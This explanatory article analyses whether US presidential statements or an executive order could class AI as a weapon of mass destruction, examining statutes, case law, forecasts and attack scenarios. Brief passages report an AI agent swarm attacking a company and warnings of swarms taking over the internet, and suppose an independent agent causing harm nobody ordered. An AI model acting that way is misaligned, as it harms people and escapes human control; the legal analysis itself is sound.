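# Declaring AI a weapon of mass destruction: what a US president's statement would commit the government to

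## The question and what presidents have said so far

A weapon of mass destruction (WMD) is, roughly, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a group officials often shorten to CBRN. A single use of such a weapon can kill a great many soldiers and bystanders, and governments have created special laws and treaties for these weapons, including specific crimes, sanctions and export controls. US law has no single definition of the term, so which weapons count depends on the statute.

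Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic produce the weights by training on enormous amounts of text, code and other data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The same model can write software, summarise a contract and explain a chemical reaction. Companies also run these models as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little human supervision.

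AI doesn't fit easily into the category of weapons of mass destruction (WMD). Unlike a warhead, a general-purpose AI model isn't designed to kill people. AI also advances so quickly that the best model of 2023 is now unremarkable, whereas a bomb from 1950 is still a nuclear weapon. A US president could still link the two, either by saying that someone might use AI as a WMD or by formally declaring that AI is one. The government's new obligations and powers would depend heavily on which of these the president chose.

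### Three things a president could say

The mildest is an **enabling statement**, a claim that AI could help someone build a WMD. For instance, a president might warn that a chatbot could guide a novice through growing and spreading a dangerous virus. The virus is the WMD, and the model's role is like that of a skilled tutor. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better the novice does with the model than with existing tools such as a search engine and a library. This kind of statement doesn't require broadening the definition of a WMD, since it already includes biological weapons.

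A **weapon statement** is the stronger claim that someone could use AI itself as a WMD, without a germ or bomb. For example, thousands of AI agents might shut down hospitals, water and electricity across a country at once. A president who says this is claiming both that software can be the weapon and that the damage could belong in the same class as a nuclear or biological attack. Both claims are open to dispute in a way that the enabling claim isn't.

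A president's statement calling AI a weapon might resemble a warning that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published in September 2026. Two months earlier, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. ABC News, in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), quoted Amodei's worry that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be "capable of taking over the entire internet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars or more in damage. In that passage Amodei measured the harm in dollars, but the case for calling something a WMD usually rests on deaths, so a president who borrowed the warning would also have to argue that such an attack could kill people.

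A **designation** is a formal act that places AI in the WMD category and tells agencies to do something about it. It would most likely be an executive order, a written directive from the president to the executive branch. Such an order can use powers that Congress has already granted, but it can't change a statute. Donald Trump set a precedent in December 2025, when he designated illicit fentanyl a WMD by executive order.

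Enabling statements (that AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction) and weapon statements (that AI is such a weapon) order nothing. This is easy to miss, because the headline "President calls AI a weapon of mass destruction" would fit a remark to reporters as well as a signed order. Even a signed order may not designate AI as a weapon. It can describe AI as a help to bomb-makers and call for a study of the problem without putting AI in any weapons category, which is more or less what Joe Biden's order did in 2023. A president who says that AI is "as dangerous as nuclear weapons" tells listeners how worried to be, but not whether AI would be the weapon or only help someone build one.

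### What forecasters expected

Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts of events, has a question on when a sitting US president will make a declaration about AI that meets one of several criteria. One criterion is labeled "AI as WMDs". Two others, "AI theft force" and "AI theft sanctions", appear to refer to threats to use force or sanctions against whoever steals American AI.

The question appears in a sidebar on the page of another Metaculus question, odelaney and PeterWildeford's *How many times will “artificial intelligence” be mentioned* (2024). A copy of the sidebar from about September 2025 gave the median forecasts of 15 people. By about November there were 16 forecasters, and the dates on that page had changed considerably.

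| Criterion | Median, about September 2025 | Median, about November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI as WMDs | 23 January 2026 | 19 July 2029 |
| AI theft sanctions | 4 January 2027 | 7 September 2029 |
| AI theft force | February 2038 | after January 2040 |

The median forecast date for "AI as WMDs" slid by about three and a half years in roughly two months. With so few forecasters, a couple of people changing their minds could have caused that shift, so neither date deserves much weight. The earlier date has also already passed. In about June 2026, Metaculus still listed the question among its AI topics, with 17 forecasters, but the list showed no date or outcome for the separate criteria.

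The label "AI as WMDs" could cover a president's passing remark that AI is such a weapon, or only a formal designation, which the word "declaration" somewhat suggests. A forecaster who would accept a passing remark should give a much earlier date than one waiting for a signed order. Some of the spread in forecasts between January 2026 and July 2029 may come from this difference in interpretation rather than from disagreement about presidents.

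A related question with more forecasters asks only whether a State of the Union address, the president's yearly speech to Congress, will mention the risk that AI could wipe out humanity. In November 2025, its 62 forecasters put the chance at 40% before 2030 and 69% before 2040.

### The record

As of 9 October 2026, there is no public record of a sitting president calling AI a WMD or designating it one. The record does contain one clear enabling claim, from Biden, and many statements that fit none of the three kinds.

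The closest a US president has come to calling AI a weapon of mass destruction may be Barack Obama's 2016 interview with Wired. He imagined an algorithm whose only job was to break into the nuclear codes and launch missiles, as an example of what a narrow but very effective system might do. He added that he had told his national security team to worry less about machines taking over the world than about hostile people getting into computer systems. In his example, the weapon of mass destruction is the missile, which the algorithm launches.

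Biden's early remarks on AI were about product safety rather than weapons. In July 2023 he announced that seven companies had made voluntary commitments on AI, and he told them they had "an obligation to make sure their technology is safe" before releasing it (The White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He named safety, security and trust as the principles behind the commitments.

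The enabling claim appeared in a formal document three months later, when Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October. The order opened with AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril" and listed national security among the things that irresponsible use could endanger. It defined a class of powerful models that call for special attention, and one mark of the class was that a model could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make or use CBRN weapons. It also told the Secretary of Homeland Security to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop such weapons. The order made the enabling claim explicitly, but the instructions that came with it were to study and report. It did not classify AI itself as a WMD. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

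In his speech to the UN General Assembly that September, Trump himself promised that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In that passage, he presented risky research on man-made pathogens as the danger and AI as part of the remedy. He acknowledged that AI could be dangerous as well as useful, but he didn't say that it could help anyone make a pathogen, so the speech falls short of an enabling statement.

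In the spring of 2026 the president briefly seemed to be changing his position. Anthropic had held back a model because of its skill at hacking, and officials were worried about the financial system. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, noted that he had voiced "some measure of support" for a "kill switch", a means of shutting an AI system down. This account is second-hand and comes from an interested party. The worry was also about hacking and banks rather than mass casualties, but support for a kill switch implies he accepted that an AI system could be dangerous enough to need shutting down.

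The movement didn't last. On 21 May Trump put off signing an order on AI because he feared it would be "a blocker", and told reporters that AI was "causing tremendous good", according to NTD's *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI* (2026). Less than two weeks later he signed a version that set up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced models before release. It says that advanced AI makes the nation stronger but will "also introduce new national security considerations", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. One could read an enabling claim into those words, but they are vague enough to support many other readings.

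The largest burst of presidential statements about AI danger so far came in September 2026, and nearly all of them denied the danger. Two Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could lead to human extinction, and Amodei had called for slower development. CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026) reports that Trump blamed "very negative forces" on 13 September for exaggerating the concerns. The next day he posted that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump then called Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a live interview and assured the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over."

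Trump's posts deny the idea of AI acting on its own against humanity. A person can think that idea is nonsense and still believe that a terrorist could get help from a chatbot, or that a hostile government could use AI agents to attack American power stations. His phrase "all other things bad", from the same post, is probably broad enough to cover those dangers too, but he didn't address them individually. Some of his other remarks from those two weeks fit poorly with the word "hoax". In *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*, Hagstrom (2026) reported him saying that AI would bring "more good than bad", which concedes some harm. ABC News also reported his boast that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things.

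A week later he repeated the charge at greater length. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) quotes a 21 September post in which he called the fear of AI more of a hoax than the Russia investigation and climate change, and wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" But he added "We will be careful", and said that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to". This was the closest Trump came in those weeks to saying what the government would do about a dangerous AI system, and he proposed ordinary law enforcement. Someone who thought of AI as a WMD would more likely have proposed using the military or sanctions.

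On 29 September, after meeting industry leaders at the White House, Trump called for "tremendous self-regulation" of AI, according to Raw Story's *Trump baffles with 'tremendous' claim after existential warning about AI* (2026). The administration announced an accord with the industry the same day, and *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Trump's call for self-regulation isn't a statement of any of the three kinds. If anything, it points away from treating AI as a WMD, since no government leaves the makers of nerve agents to regulate themselves. A president who meant to call AI a WMD would have to explain why he had just proposed self-regulation for it.

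Trump also signed an order that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By 9 October he was calling anyone who still used the old term "the enemy". The order binds only federal agencies, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*. If this administration ever designated AI a WMD, the designating order might therefore not contain the words "artificial intelligence".

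## How law defines a weapon of mass destruction

The phrase "weapon of mass destruction" is older than the atomic bomb. W. Seth Carus of the US National Defense University, in *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"* (2012), traced it to Christmas 1937, when the Archbishop of Canterbury spoke with dread of another great war. He was probably thinking of the aircraft that had bombed cities in Spain and China that year. Most later definitions leave out the conventional bombs those aircraft dropped.

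Diplomats adopted similar language after Hiroshima. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada proposed that the new United Nations eliminate atomic weapons and other major weapons "adaptable to mass destruction". The UN General Assembly repeated that phrase in its first resolution, in January 1946, but did not list the other weapons it meant.

### The 1948 definition

In 1947 the UN Security Council created a Commission for Conventional Armaments to work on reducing ordinary weapons, while another commission dealt with atomic weapons and other WMD. The conventional commission needed to know which weapons fell outside its remit, so it drew up the list in August 1948.

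Its definition named atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. It also covered "any weapons developed in the future which have characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the other weapons on the list.

The clause on future weapons matters most for a new technology. It covers any weapon with a comparable destructive effect, even one that uses no germ, poison or explosion. It is unclear how large the effect must be, because the weapon could be comparable to an atomic bomb or to a chemical weapon, and a chemical attack may kill far fewer people. The commission also did not explain whether "destructive effect" means deaths, or whether wrecking a country's power supply would count.

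The UN General Assembly endorsed the 1948 definition in 1977, and it is the closest thing to an agreed international definition. Several treaties, including the Outer Space Treaty, use the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" without defining it. The 1948 definition isn't a US statute, so American prosecutors can't charge anyone under it.

Carus found dozens of official definitions and sorted them into a few groups. The narrowest covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Others add radiological weapons, and some also add high explosives. The broadest includes other means of causing massive disruption, such as cyberattacks. A president who called software a WMD would be using the term in roughly that last sense, while Congress has mostly used the narrower definitions.

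### Four American statutes

The United States Code groups federal statutes by subject into numbered titles. For example, "18 U.S.C. 2332a" means section 2332a of title 18, which deals with crime. Del Terzo and Dunne (2025) counted at least four definitions of a WMD across the Code in *When Is a Drug a Weapon?*, an article on the order that designated fentanyl a WMD.

Prosecutors use the definition in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 2332a*, which makes it a crime to use a WMD, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to use one. A 1996 law on preparing for terrorist attacks added another, now in *Title 50—War and National Defense § 2302*. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs spying on foreign powers and their agents inside the United States, has had its own definition since 2008, in *Title 50—War and National Defense § 1801*. Congress enacted the last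 definition in 2007, acting on recommendations of the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks. It is in the chapter that begins with *Title 50—War and National Defense § 2901*.

| Definition | Weapons covered | Is mass harm required? | Intent or capability? | What the definition is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 2332a(c)(2) | Bombs, grenades and other "destructive devices"; chemical, biological and radiation weapons | No | Chemical weapons must be "designed or intended" to kill or seriously injure; radiation weapons must be "designed" to release a dangerous dose; no such test for biological weapons or bombs | The crime of using a WMD |
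| 50 U.S.C. 2302(1) | Any "weapon or device" that works through toxic chemicals, a disease organism or radiation | Yes, death or serious injury to "a significant number of people" | Either one is enough | Federal preparation for WMD terrorism |
| 50 U.S.C. 1801(p) | Explosive, incendiary and poison gas devices; chemical, biological and radiation weapons | Yes, "a mass casualty incident" or harm to "a significant number of persons" | Design, intent or capability; any one is enough | Foreign intelligence surveillance of people and groups that spread WMD |
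| 50 U.S.C. 2902(2) | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and the materials used to make them | No | Neither | International work to stop the spread of WMD |

Each definition applies only to its own section, chapter or subchapter. An object can therefore be a WMD for a prosecutor but not for an intelligence agency. An official can use a power attached to the term only if the object meets the definition that goes with that power.

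Three of the four definitions don't mention nuclear weapons, though these still qualify because they release radiation. The 2007 definition names nuclear weapons but not radiological ones, so it's unclear whether it covers a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. It does cover raw ingredients, so plutonium meant for a warhead is itself a WMD under that definition.

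The same chapter separately defines "items of proliferation concern", which are sensitive equipment and technology. The definition draws on lists that include software with both nuclear and ordinary uses. In 2007, Congress therefore distinguished the tools that help someone build a WMD from the WMD itself. This is close to the distinction between an enabling statement about AI (that it helps someone build a WMD) and a weapon statement (that it is one).

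### Type and effect

Del Terzo and Dunne see two approaches in these statutes. A definition by type covers a weapon because of what it is, regardless of how much harm it can do. A definition by effect also requires that the weapon be able, or at least meant, to harm many people. The criminal statute and the 2007 chapter define WMD by type, while the 1996 law and the surveillance act define it by effect.

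Under the criminal statute, a pipe bomb is a weapon of mass destruction, even though it is only a length of pipe packed with explosive and may injure one person or nobody. The statute covers any "destructive device", a term it borrows from federal gun law. That term includes any explosive, incendiary or poison gas bomb, according to the text on govinfo, the government's site for official documents. Prosecutors don't have to show that the bomb could have killed a crowd. Courts have applied the statute to defendants with pipe bombs, as Del Terzo and Dunne note, and anyone convicted under it can be sentenced to life in prison.

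The same bomb does not meet the 1996 or 2007 definition, because neither covers explosives. Under the surveillance act, it counts only if someone designed or intended it to cause a mass casualty incident, or if it could cause one.

The definitions "by effect" cover only certain types of weapon and add a test of scale. None of them covers a weapon simply because it can kill a great many people. Timothy McVeigh's truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, and prosecutors charged him with using a WMD. The bomb would also meet the surveillance act's test. But it would fall outside the 1996 definition because it killed by blast rather than by poison, disease or radiation.

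The criminal definition, which Del Terzo and Dunne call the broadest of the four, is the broadest in scale, since a poison meant for a single victim can qualify. But it covers a chemical weapon only if someone designed it or intended it to kill or seriously injure, whereas under the 1996 law the capability is enough. A railway tank car full of chlorine could kill many people if it burst, but it was designed to carry chlorine, so the criminal definition doesn't cover it unless someone means to use it as a weapon. The 1996 definition might cover it without that intent, if a court were willing to call a tank car a "device".

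The tests of scale are vague too. Congress never said how many people make "a significant number", and the surveillance act doesn't define a "mass casualty incident". It's also unclear whether the harm has to come all at once. Mirasola (2026), in *The Fentanyl Executive Order and Domestic Military Deployments*, takes the 1996 wording to mean something like a mechanism that releases a poison and hurts many people "at a single time". That reading is natural, although the statute doesn't mention timing. Del Terzo and Dunne set out an argument that could get around it. A kilogram of fentanyl holds about 500,000 lethal doses, so a large shipment has the capability to kill many people even if dealers sell it one dose at a time. Their argument relies on the possibility that someone releases the whole shipment, which isn't how the drug has killed Americans.

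### How new weapons get in

None of the four statutes has anything like the UN's clause on future weapons. If a new kind of weapon doesn't fit one of the existing categories, Congress has to add it.

Of the four, only the criminal definition has changed in substance since Congress enacted it. The 1994 version covered chemical weapons only with the words "poison gas", which Congress replaced in 1996 with the present wording on toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients used to make them. In 2002 it replaced "a disease organism" with wording that also covers toxins, which are poisons from living things, and vectors, which carry a disease to its victims. From 1998 to 2004 the offence excluded chemical weapons, which Congress had covered in a separate crime, so a nerve gas attack on a crowd in those years would have been a grave federal crime but not use of a weapon of mass destruction.

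Congress can also deal with a new danger without calling it a WMD. To let intelligence agencies collect more information on the foreign drug trade, in 2024 it expanded the surveillance act's definition of foreign intelligence to include the international production, distribution or financing of drugs "driving overdose deaths". It left the act's definition of a WMD unchanged. The new wording covered fentanyl more than a year before Trump's order called the drug a WMD.

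### The statute with no definition

Section 282 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the military help the Justice Department in certain emergencies involving a weapon of mass destruction, but it never defines the term. Trump's fentanyl order cites this section, so the term's meaning there matters in practice.

Del Terzo and Dunne would take the definition from the criminal statute. Section 282 covers military help with enforcing three criminal laws, including the one against using a WMD. On their view, it would be odd for the term to mean one thing in that criminal law and another in the law on helping to enforce it.

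Mirasola looks instead to the 1996 Act on preparing for terrorism, which created section 282. That Act had its own definition, the one that requires harm to a significant number of people. The notes in the U.S. Code support his reading, because they show that the definition originally applied to "this title", meaning title XIV of the Act, which also contained section 282.

A court could still decide that the definition governs only the provisions that stayed with it, because the 1996 Act inserted section 282 into a different part of the Code, the one on the armed forces. Later amendments also give Del Terzo and Dunne some support. Section 282 at first covered only a "biological or chemical" WMD and didn't mention section 2332a, the general WMD crime. In 2011 Congress deleted those two adjectives and added a reference to section 2332a, which looks like an effort to bring the two laws into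 line. But the deletion also fits Mirasola's reading, because it extended section 282 to radiation weapons, the remaining item in the 1996 definition.

Section 283, which Congress passed in 2015, is weak evidence for the opposite reading, that section 282 doesn't treat every bomb as a WMD. It lets the military help respond to bombings of public places, government buildings, transport systems and infrastructure. Congress would have had less need for section 283 if section 282 already covered every bomb, but section 283 would still have been useful because it doesn't require the same finding of an emergency.

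Mirasola's reading is probably better, because his definition comes from the same title of the same Act and does not depend on an inference from a cross-reference. Neither article cites a court decision on the question. The choice matters most for small attacks. A pipe bomb would be a WMD on Del Terzo and Dunne's reading but not on Mirasola's, although section 282's other conditions would still rule out military help in most such cases. A weapon that is neither a bomb nor chemical, biological or radiological would not be a WMD on either reading, which would be a problem for a statement declaring AI to be one.

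### The Defense Department's definition

The Defense Department has its own definition for planning and training. ATrain Education's *Nevada*, a course for health workers, quotes a 2019 department document that limits the term to CBRN weapons, and only to those that can do "a high order of destruction" or kill and injure people on a mass scale. A weapon must therefore be one of these four types and be able to do large-scale damage. A pipe bomb meets neither condition. Because the definition says "destruction or causing mass casualties", enormous physical destruction with few deaths could be enough, but only if one of the four types of weapon caused it.

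The full entry excludes the means of delivery when it is separable from the weapon, so a nuclear warhead is a WMD but the missile that carries it isn't. The missile-launching algorithm Obama imagined would be even further removed from the weapon than the missile is.

The department's definition included high-yield explosives until 2009. Removing them didn't take an act of Congress, because the definition is military doctrine rather than law. A president could order the department to add AI. Officers would then have to plan and train with AI in the category, but the four statutory definitions would not change.

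## Whether AI meets the legal definitions

A president can't change the four statutory definitions, so AI is a WMD under them only if it already meets at least one. It would have to be a weapon or device that works through poison, disease or radiation or, in two of the statutes, through an explosion.

A frontier model on a company's server clearly doesn't meet the legal definitions. People can argue about whether a file of numbers is a "device", but it contains no germ, poison, explosive or radioactive material, and its makers designed it for ordinary work.

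Fentanyl is a useful comparison. Del Terzo and Dunne found three obstacles to treating the drug as a chemical weapon under the criminal statute. It was developed as a medical painkiller, dealers want their customers alive, and users take it willingly, unlike the victims of a chemical attack. AI was also developed for other purposes. It fits better than fentanyl on intent, because a terrorist who uses a model does want people to die. But fentanyl is at least a toxic chemical, while AI doesn't kill by any of the means listed in the legal definitions.

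### Four roles for AI in an attack

A president worried about AI would be thinking of an attack rather than a file on a server. AI could play at least four roles in one:

- An adviser explains to a person how to make or use a CBRN weapon.
- A cyberattack tool breaks into computer systems on its user's behalf.
- A controller steers armed machines such as drones.
- An independent agent does harm that no person ordered.

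A Defense Department information centre published an older scheme that covers some of the same ground. In *The Future of Destruction*, Nichols (2018) set out a matrix of three ways AI could be linked to mass destruction: as a weapon in itself, as an "agent of control" that steers another weapon, and as an "agent of design" that helps invent one. The matrix also separates existing uses from possible future ones. For control, Nichols cited guided missiles already in service. For design, he found very little and had to borrow examples from neighbouring fields, such as software that predicts the outcome of chemical reactions.

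The matrix sorts technologies without applying any legal test, as the breadth of its "weapon in itself" mode shows. Nichols included both hacking programs and programs that spread falsehoods on social media, then discussed mass unemployment and financial collapse. Nichols admitted that these may not look like the results of a conventional WMD. The article left even the WMD status of robots that fire weapons "open for debate".

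The matrix has no separate place for the independent agent, although Nichols counted the loss of human control as one of the two greatest fears about AI. Such an agent also fits the statutes badly. An agent pursuing its own goal might, for example, cause the release of a poison. The criminal statute covers a chemical weapon only if someone designed or intended it to kill, and Congress never said whether a machine's design or intent counts. The 1996 definition avoids this problem because it requires only the capability to kill. Under either law, the poison is much more likely than the agent to qualify as the WMD.

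### A model that helps make a pathogen

Suppose a man with almost no training wants to start an epidemic. A chatbot coaches him through the work and corrects his mistakes, and he releases a dangerous virus in an airport.

The virus meets every element. It is a disease organism, he means it to kill, and using it that way makes it a weapon in any ordinary sense. If it spreads easily from person to person, it can harm a significant number of people, so it also meets the definitions that require harm on that scale.

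The chatbot supplied knowledge but did not itself infect anyone. If supplying knowledge makes it a WMD, then a good microbiology textbook is presumably one too. The chatbot may be far more useful to a novice, but none of the definitions depends on how much help something provides.

The 2007 definition also covers raw ingredients, but by this it means chemical, biological and nuclear materials, which don't include AI models.

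A model trained specifically to design pathogens would be a harder case, because its maker's purpose might satisfy a test of intent. But the model couldn't make anyone ill until somebody turned its output into a living organism, and that organism would be the WMD. None of the four statutes would support designating the model itself, though a president could still make an enabling statement about it.

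### A cyberattack that releases toxic gas

Suppose attackers want to kill the people of a town beside a chemical plant. They send AI agents into the plant's control system, and the agents release toxic gas from a tank, which drifts over the houses.

The gas is a toxic chemical, and the attackers intend its release to kill. It's less clear that a storage tank can be a "weapon". In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), the security consultant Zachary Kallenborn used chemical plants as an example of things terrorists could use for mass killing that are not inherently WMD. That is true of a plant in normal operation, but under the criminal statute, as with the railway tank car full of chlorine, the attackers' intent can make up for the builders' innocent design. On the most natural reading, the gas becomes a WMD once the attackers use it as one.

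Software itself also has its best chance of qualifying in this case. The criminal statute covers a weapon intended to kill through the release of toxic chemicals, and it doesn't say the weapon has to contain them. Code written to release the gas is intended to kill in that way, so if code can be a "weapon", this code arguably meets every element. The 1996 law helps the argument by adding the word "device", since a program that releases gas from a tank isn't so far from the poison-releasing mechanism Mirasola had in mind.

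The argument is much weaker for the general-purpose model that runs the agents, because its makers didn't intend anyone's death. If the 1996 law's capability test made any model able to open the valves a WMD, whatever its purpose, it would also make WMDs of a wrench and the plant's own control software.

If the agents instead cut off power to hospitals across a region, just as many people might die. But the attack wouldn't use poison, disease, radiation or explosions, so nothing involved, including the AI, would be a WMD under any of the four statutes. A president who made a weapon statement about AI would probably be thinking of an attack like this one.

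### *Bond v. United States*

Whether attack code is a "weapon" depends partly on how broadly judges are willing to read the word. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in the case of Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania who learned that her husband had fathered a child with her closest friend. Over several months, Bond went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread two toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and door knob. The friend burned her thumb once and rinsed it with water.

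Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon. They relied on section 229 of title 18, part of the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Section 229 covers any toxic chemical unless the person intends it for a peaceful purpose. Its literal wording covered what Bond had done, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

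In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court reversed the judgment. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that nobody speaking ordinary English would say Bond had used a chemical weapon. He took "weapon" to suggest an instrument of combat. He pointed out that, on the government's reading, a parent who thought about poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon. Roberts also relied on federalism. Congress usually leaves local crimes to the states, and he found no clear sign that it meant to do otherwise here.

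The case makes it harder to stretch the WMD category to software. The Court refused to apply a definition even though its words covered the facts, so it would have even less reason to apply a WMD definition whose words don't cover software. The goldfish example also weakens the argument that general-purpose models qualify because of their capabilities. On that reading, every company with a frontier model would possess a WMD, which is the kind of result Roberts was trying to avoid.

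Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that Bond should win but rejected this reasoning. According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana, he thought the majority had no reason to consult the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon". His objection has less force for the WMD statutes. The definition in section 229 doesn't require a "weapon", as Mirasola notes, so Roberts took the idea from the term that Congress was defining. In the WMD statutes, the definition itself includes the word "weapon", which Congress didn't explain. A judge who shared Scalia's view would still have to decide what an ordinary person means by it.

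*Bond* wouldn't protect the people who attacked the chemical plant, though. Roberts called the Court's analysis "appropriately limited" and said it left the government free to prosecute terrorism and acts that could cause mass suffering. He allowed that Bond's chemicals might be chemical weapons if someone used them to poison a city's water supply. So an ordinary industrial substance can become a weapon through the way someone uses it, which supports treating the gas as a WMD. It's less clear whether attack code is a weapon. The opinion's dictionary examples are a gun, a missile and a sword, which are all solid objects, but a program written to gas a town could reasonably be called an instrument of attack.

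### The older argument over cyber weapons

American military writers were arguing about cyberattacks and WMD well before today's AI agents existed. In 2004 the Joint Chiefs of Staff used a broader term, "weapons of mass destruction or effect", in a footnote to their military strategy. Benjamin Hatch, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, later made a narrower proposal in *Defining a Class of Cyber Weapons as WMD* (2018). He wanted to classify as WMD only cyber weapons designed to cause mass casualties or mass destruction, and to keep treating the rest as ordinary military tools.

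Hatch used three conditions from Al Mauroni, an Air Force specialist on WMD. A WMD must be fundamentally designed as a weapon, it must be able to cause more than a thousand deaths or injuries at one time and place, and international conventions must treat it as a special category.

On design, Hatch's example was Stuxnet, a good one because the code had no purpose other than to damage centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. On casualties, Hatch took three scenarios from the Defense Department's manual on the law of war: an attack that causes a meltdown at a nuclear plant, one that opens a dam above a populated area, and one that disables air traffic control so that aircraft crash. Hatch acknowledged that no cyberattack had yet had effects on that scale. Of the three, only the meltdown would kill through a mechanism listed in the American statutes.

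Hatch had the most trouble with the condition about conventions, because no such convention existed. Hatch argued that diplomats had met the "spirit" of it when a group of UN experts agreed in 2013 that international law applies in cyberspace. This argument is weak, because international law also applies to rifles, which are not treated as a special category.

Hatch also described the opposing views. A RAND study that the Air Force commissioned in 2008 concluded that strategic cyberwar on its own would annoy an enemy without disarming it. Hatch replied that the weapons had improved since then. In 2014 John Caves and Seth Carus of the National Defense University advised against the WMD label because it might lead to limits on weapons that the United States wanted to keep. Their 2021 update, *The Future of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, listed AI among the emerging technologies that bear on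 WMD, along with biotechnology and 3D printing. They expected such technologies to improve weapons and make some existing capabilities easier to obtain, which is closer to an enabling statement than a weapon statement.

Hatch's class would not include a general-purpose frontier AI agent, which is what a government would want to control before an attack. In 2018, an attacker needed code designed for the purpose, and that design could mark the code as a weapon. An attacker with a capable general-purpose agent might only have to tell it what to do, though the code it wrote for the attack could still fall into Hatch's class.

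### An armed drone swarm

A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and adjust to one another as they pursue a common goal. Suppose a swarm of a thousand attacks a city, and AI chooses the targets without a person approving each strike. Whether anything in the attack is a WMD depends on what the drones carry.

| Payload | Criminal statute | 1996 law | Surveillance act | 2007 law |
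|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grenades | Yes, even a single one | No | Yes, if they are meant to cause mass casualties or could do so | No |
| Ordinary rifles | No | No | No | No |
| Nerve agent | Yes | Yes, if it is meant to harm many people or could do so | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |

Using AI doesn't change any of these answers. Under the criminal statute, a grenade on a single human-piloted drone would be a WMD, but a thousand autonomous drones with rifles would not. When drones carry nerve agent, the nerve agent is the WMD and the drones only deliver it. Viveros Álvarez (2024), a Mexican lawyer who has served on a UN advisory body on AI, accepts this last point in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*. She otherwise argues that large swarms are WMD whatever munitions they carry.

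Kallenborn made the fullest case for that view in 2020. Because the official definitions conflict, he looked for the reasons people separate WMD from conventional weapons and found three: the scale of the harm, the moral objection to weapons that can't spare civilians, and unusual ways of killing such as disease and radiation.

Kallenborn argued that a drone swarm can pass any threshold of scale because its owner can keep adding drones. Writing for the Modern War Institute, he noted that Intel had flown 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 by 2018. It is more reasonable to count a swarm as one weapon than a thousand rifles, because the drones coordinate their own actions, while the rifles need a thousand soldiers. His *In Defense of ‘WMD’* suggested a rough baseline for mass destruction of a thousand drones, each carrying a hand grenade's worth of explosive, though he admitted that the figure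 was somewhat arbitrary.

The moral argument applies only to swarms that are armed and fully autonomous, meaning they move and choose targets by themselves. Kallenborn thought such swarms couldn't reliably tell a farmer with a rake from a soldier with a rifle. Viveros Álvarez adds that one drone's error could spread to the others. If it mistook a school bus for a target, the others might attack more school buses.

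This argument depends on the quality of the software, as Kallenborn recognised. He cited the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thinks robots may eventually distinguish soldiers from civilians better than people do, and accepted that future swarms might stop being indiscriminate. A software update could then take a swarm out of the WMD category, which is odd for a legal category and could not happen with nerve gas, because no update can make the gas spare civilians.

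Kallenborn conceded that drone swarms do not kill in an unusual way. A swarm uses ordinary bombs and bullets unless someone loads it with something worse. This matters in practice because much of the government's work on WMD consists of detectors, protective suits and vaccines, which are no use against conventional weapons such as grenades.

Viveros Álvarez relies on international law, but her authorities are weak. She cites two dissenting opinions from judges of the International Court of Justice, which aren't binding. One of the judges based his objection to nuclear weapons on their ability to "kill millions" in a single use, a standard almost no swarm would meet. Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which isn't about WMD. Caves and Carus likewise put unmanned systems in their chapter on delivery vehicles.

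Kallenborn nevertheless wanted the US government to state formally that armed, fully autonomous swarms are WMD. A president who took his advice would be making a weapon statement about one kind of AI-controlled weapon, and would have a much better argument than anyone has for calling AI in general a WMD.

### The UN clause on future weapons

The UN's 1948 clause covers future weapons of comparable destructive effect. The argument for counting AI as a WMD under this clause is that frontier AI didn't exist in 1948 and an attack with it might kill as many people as a chemical attack. Viveros Álvarez applies the clause to swarms in the same way, and she is right that it doesn't limit the category to CBRN.

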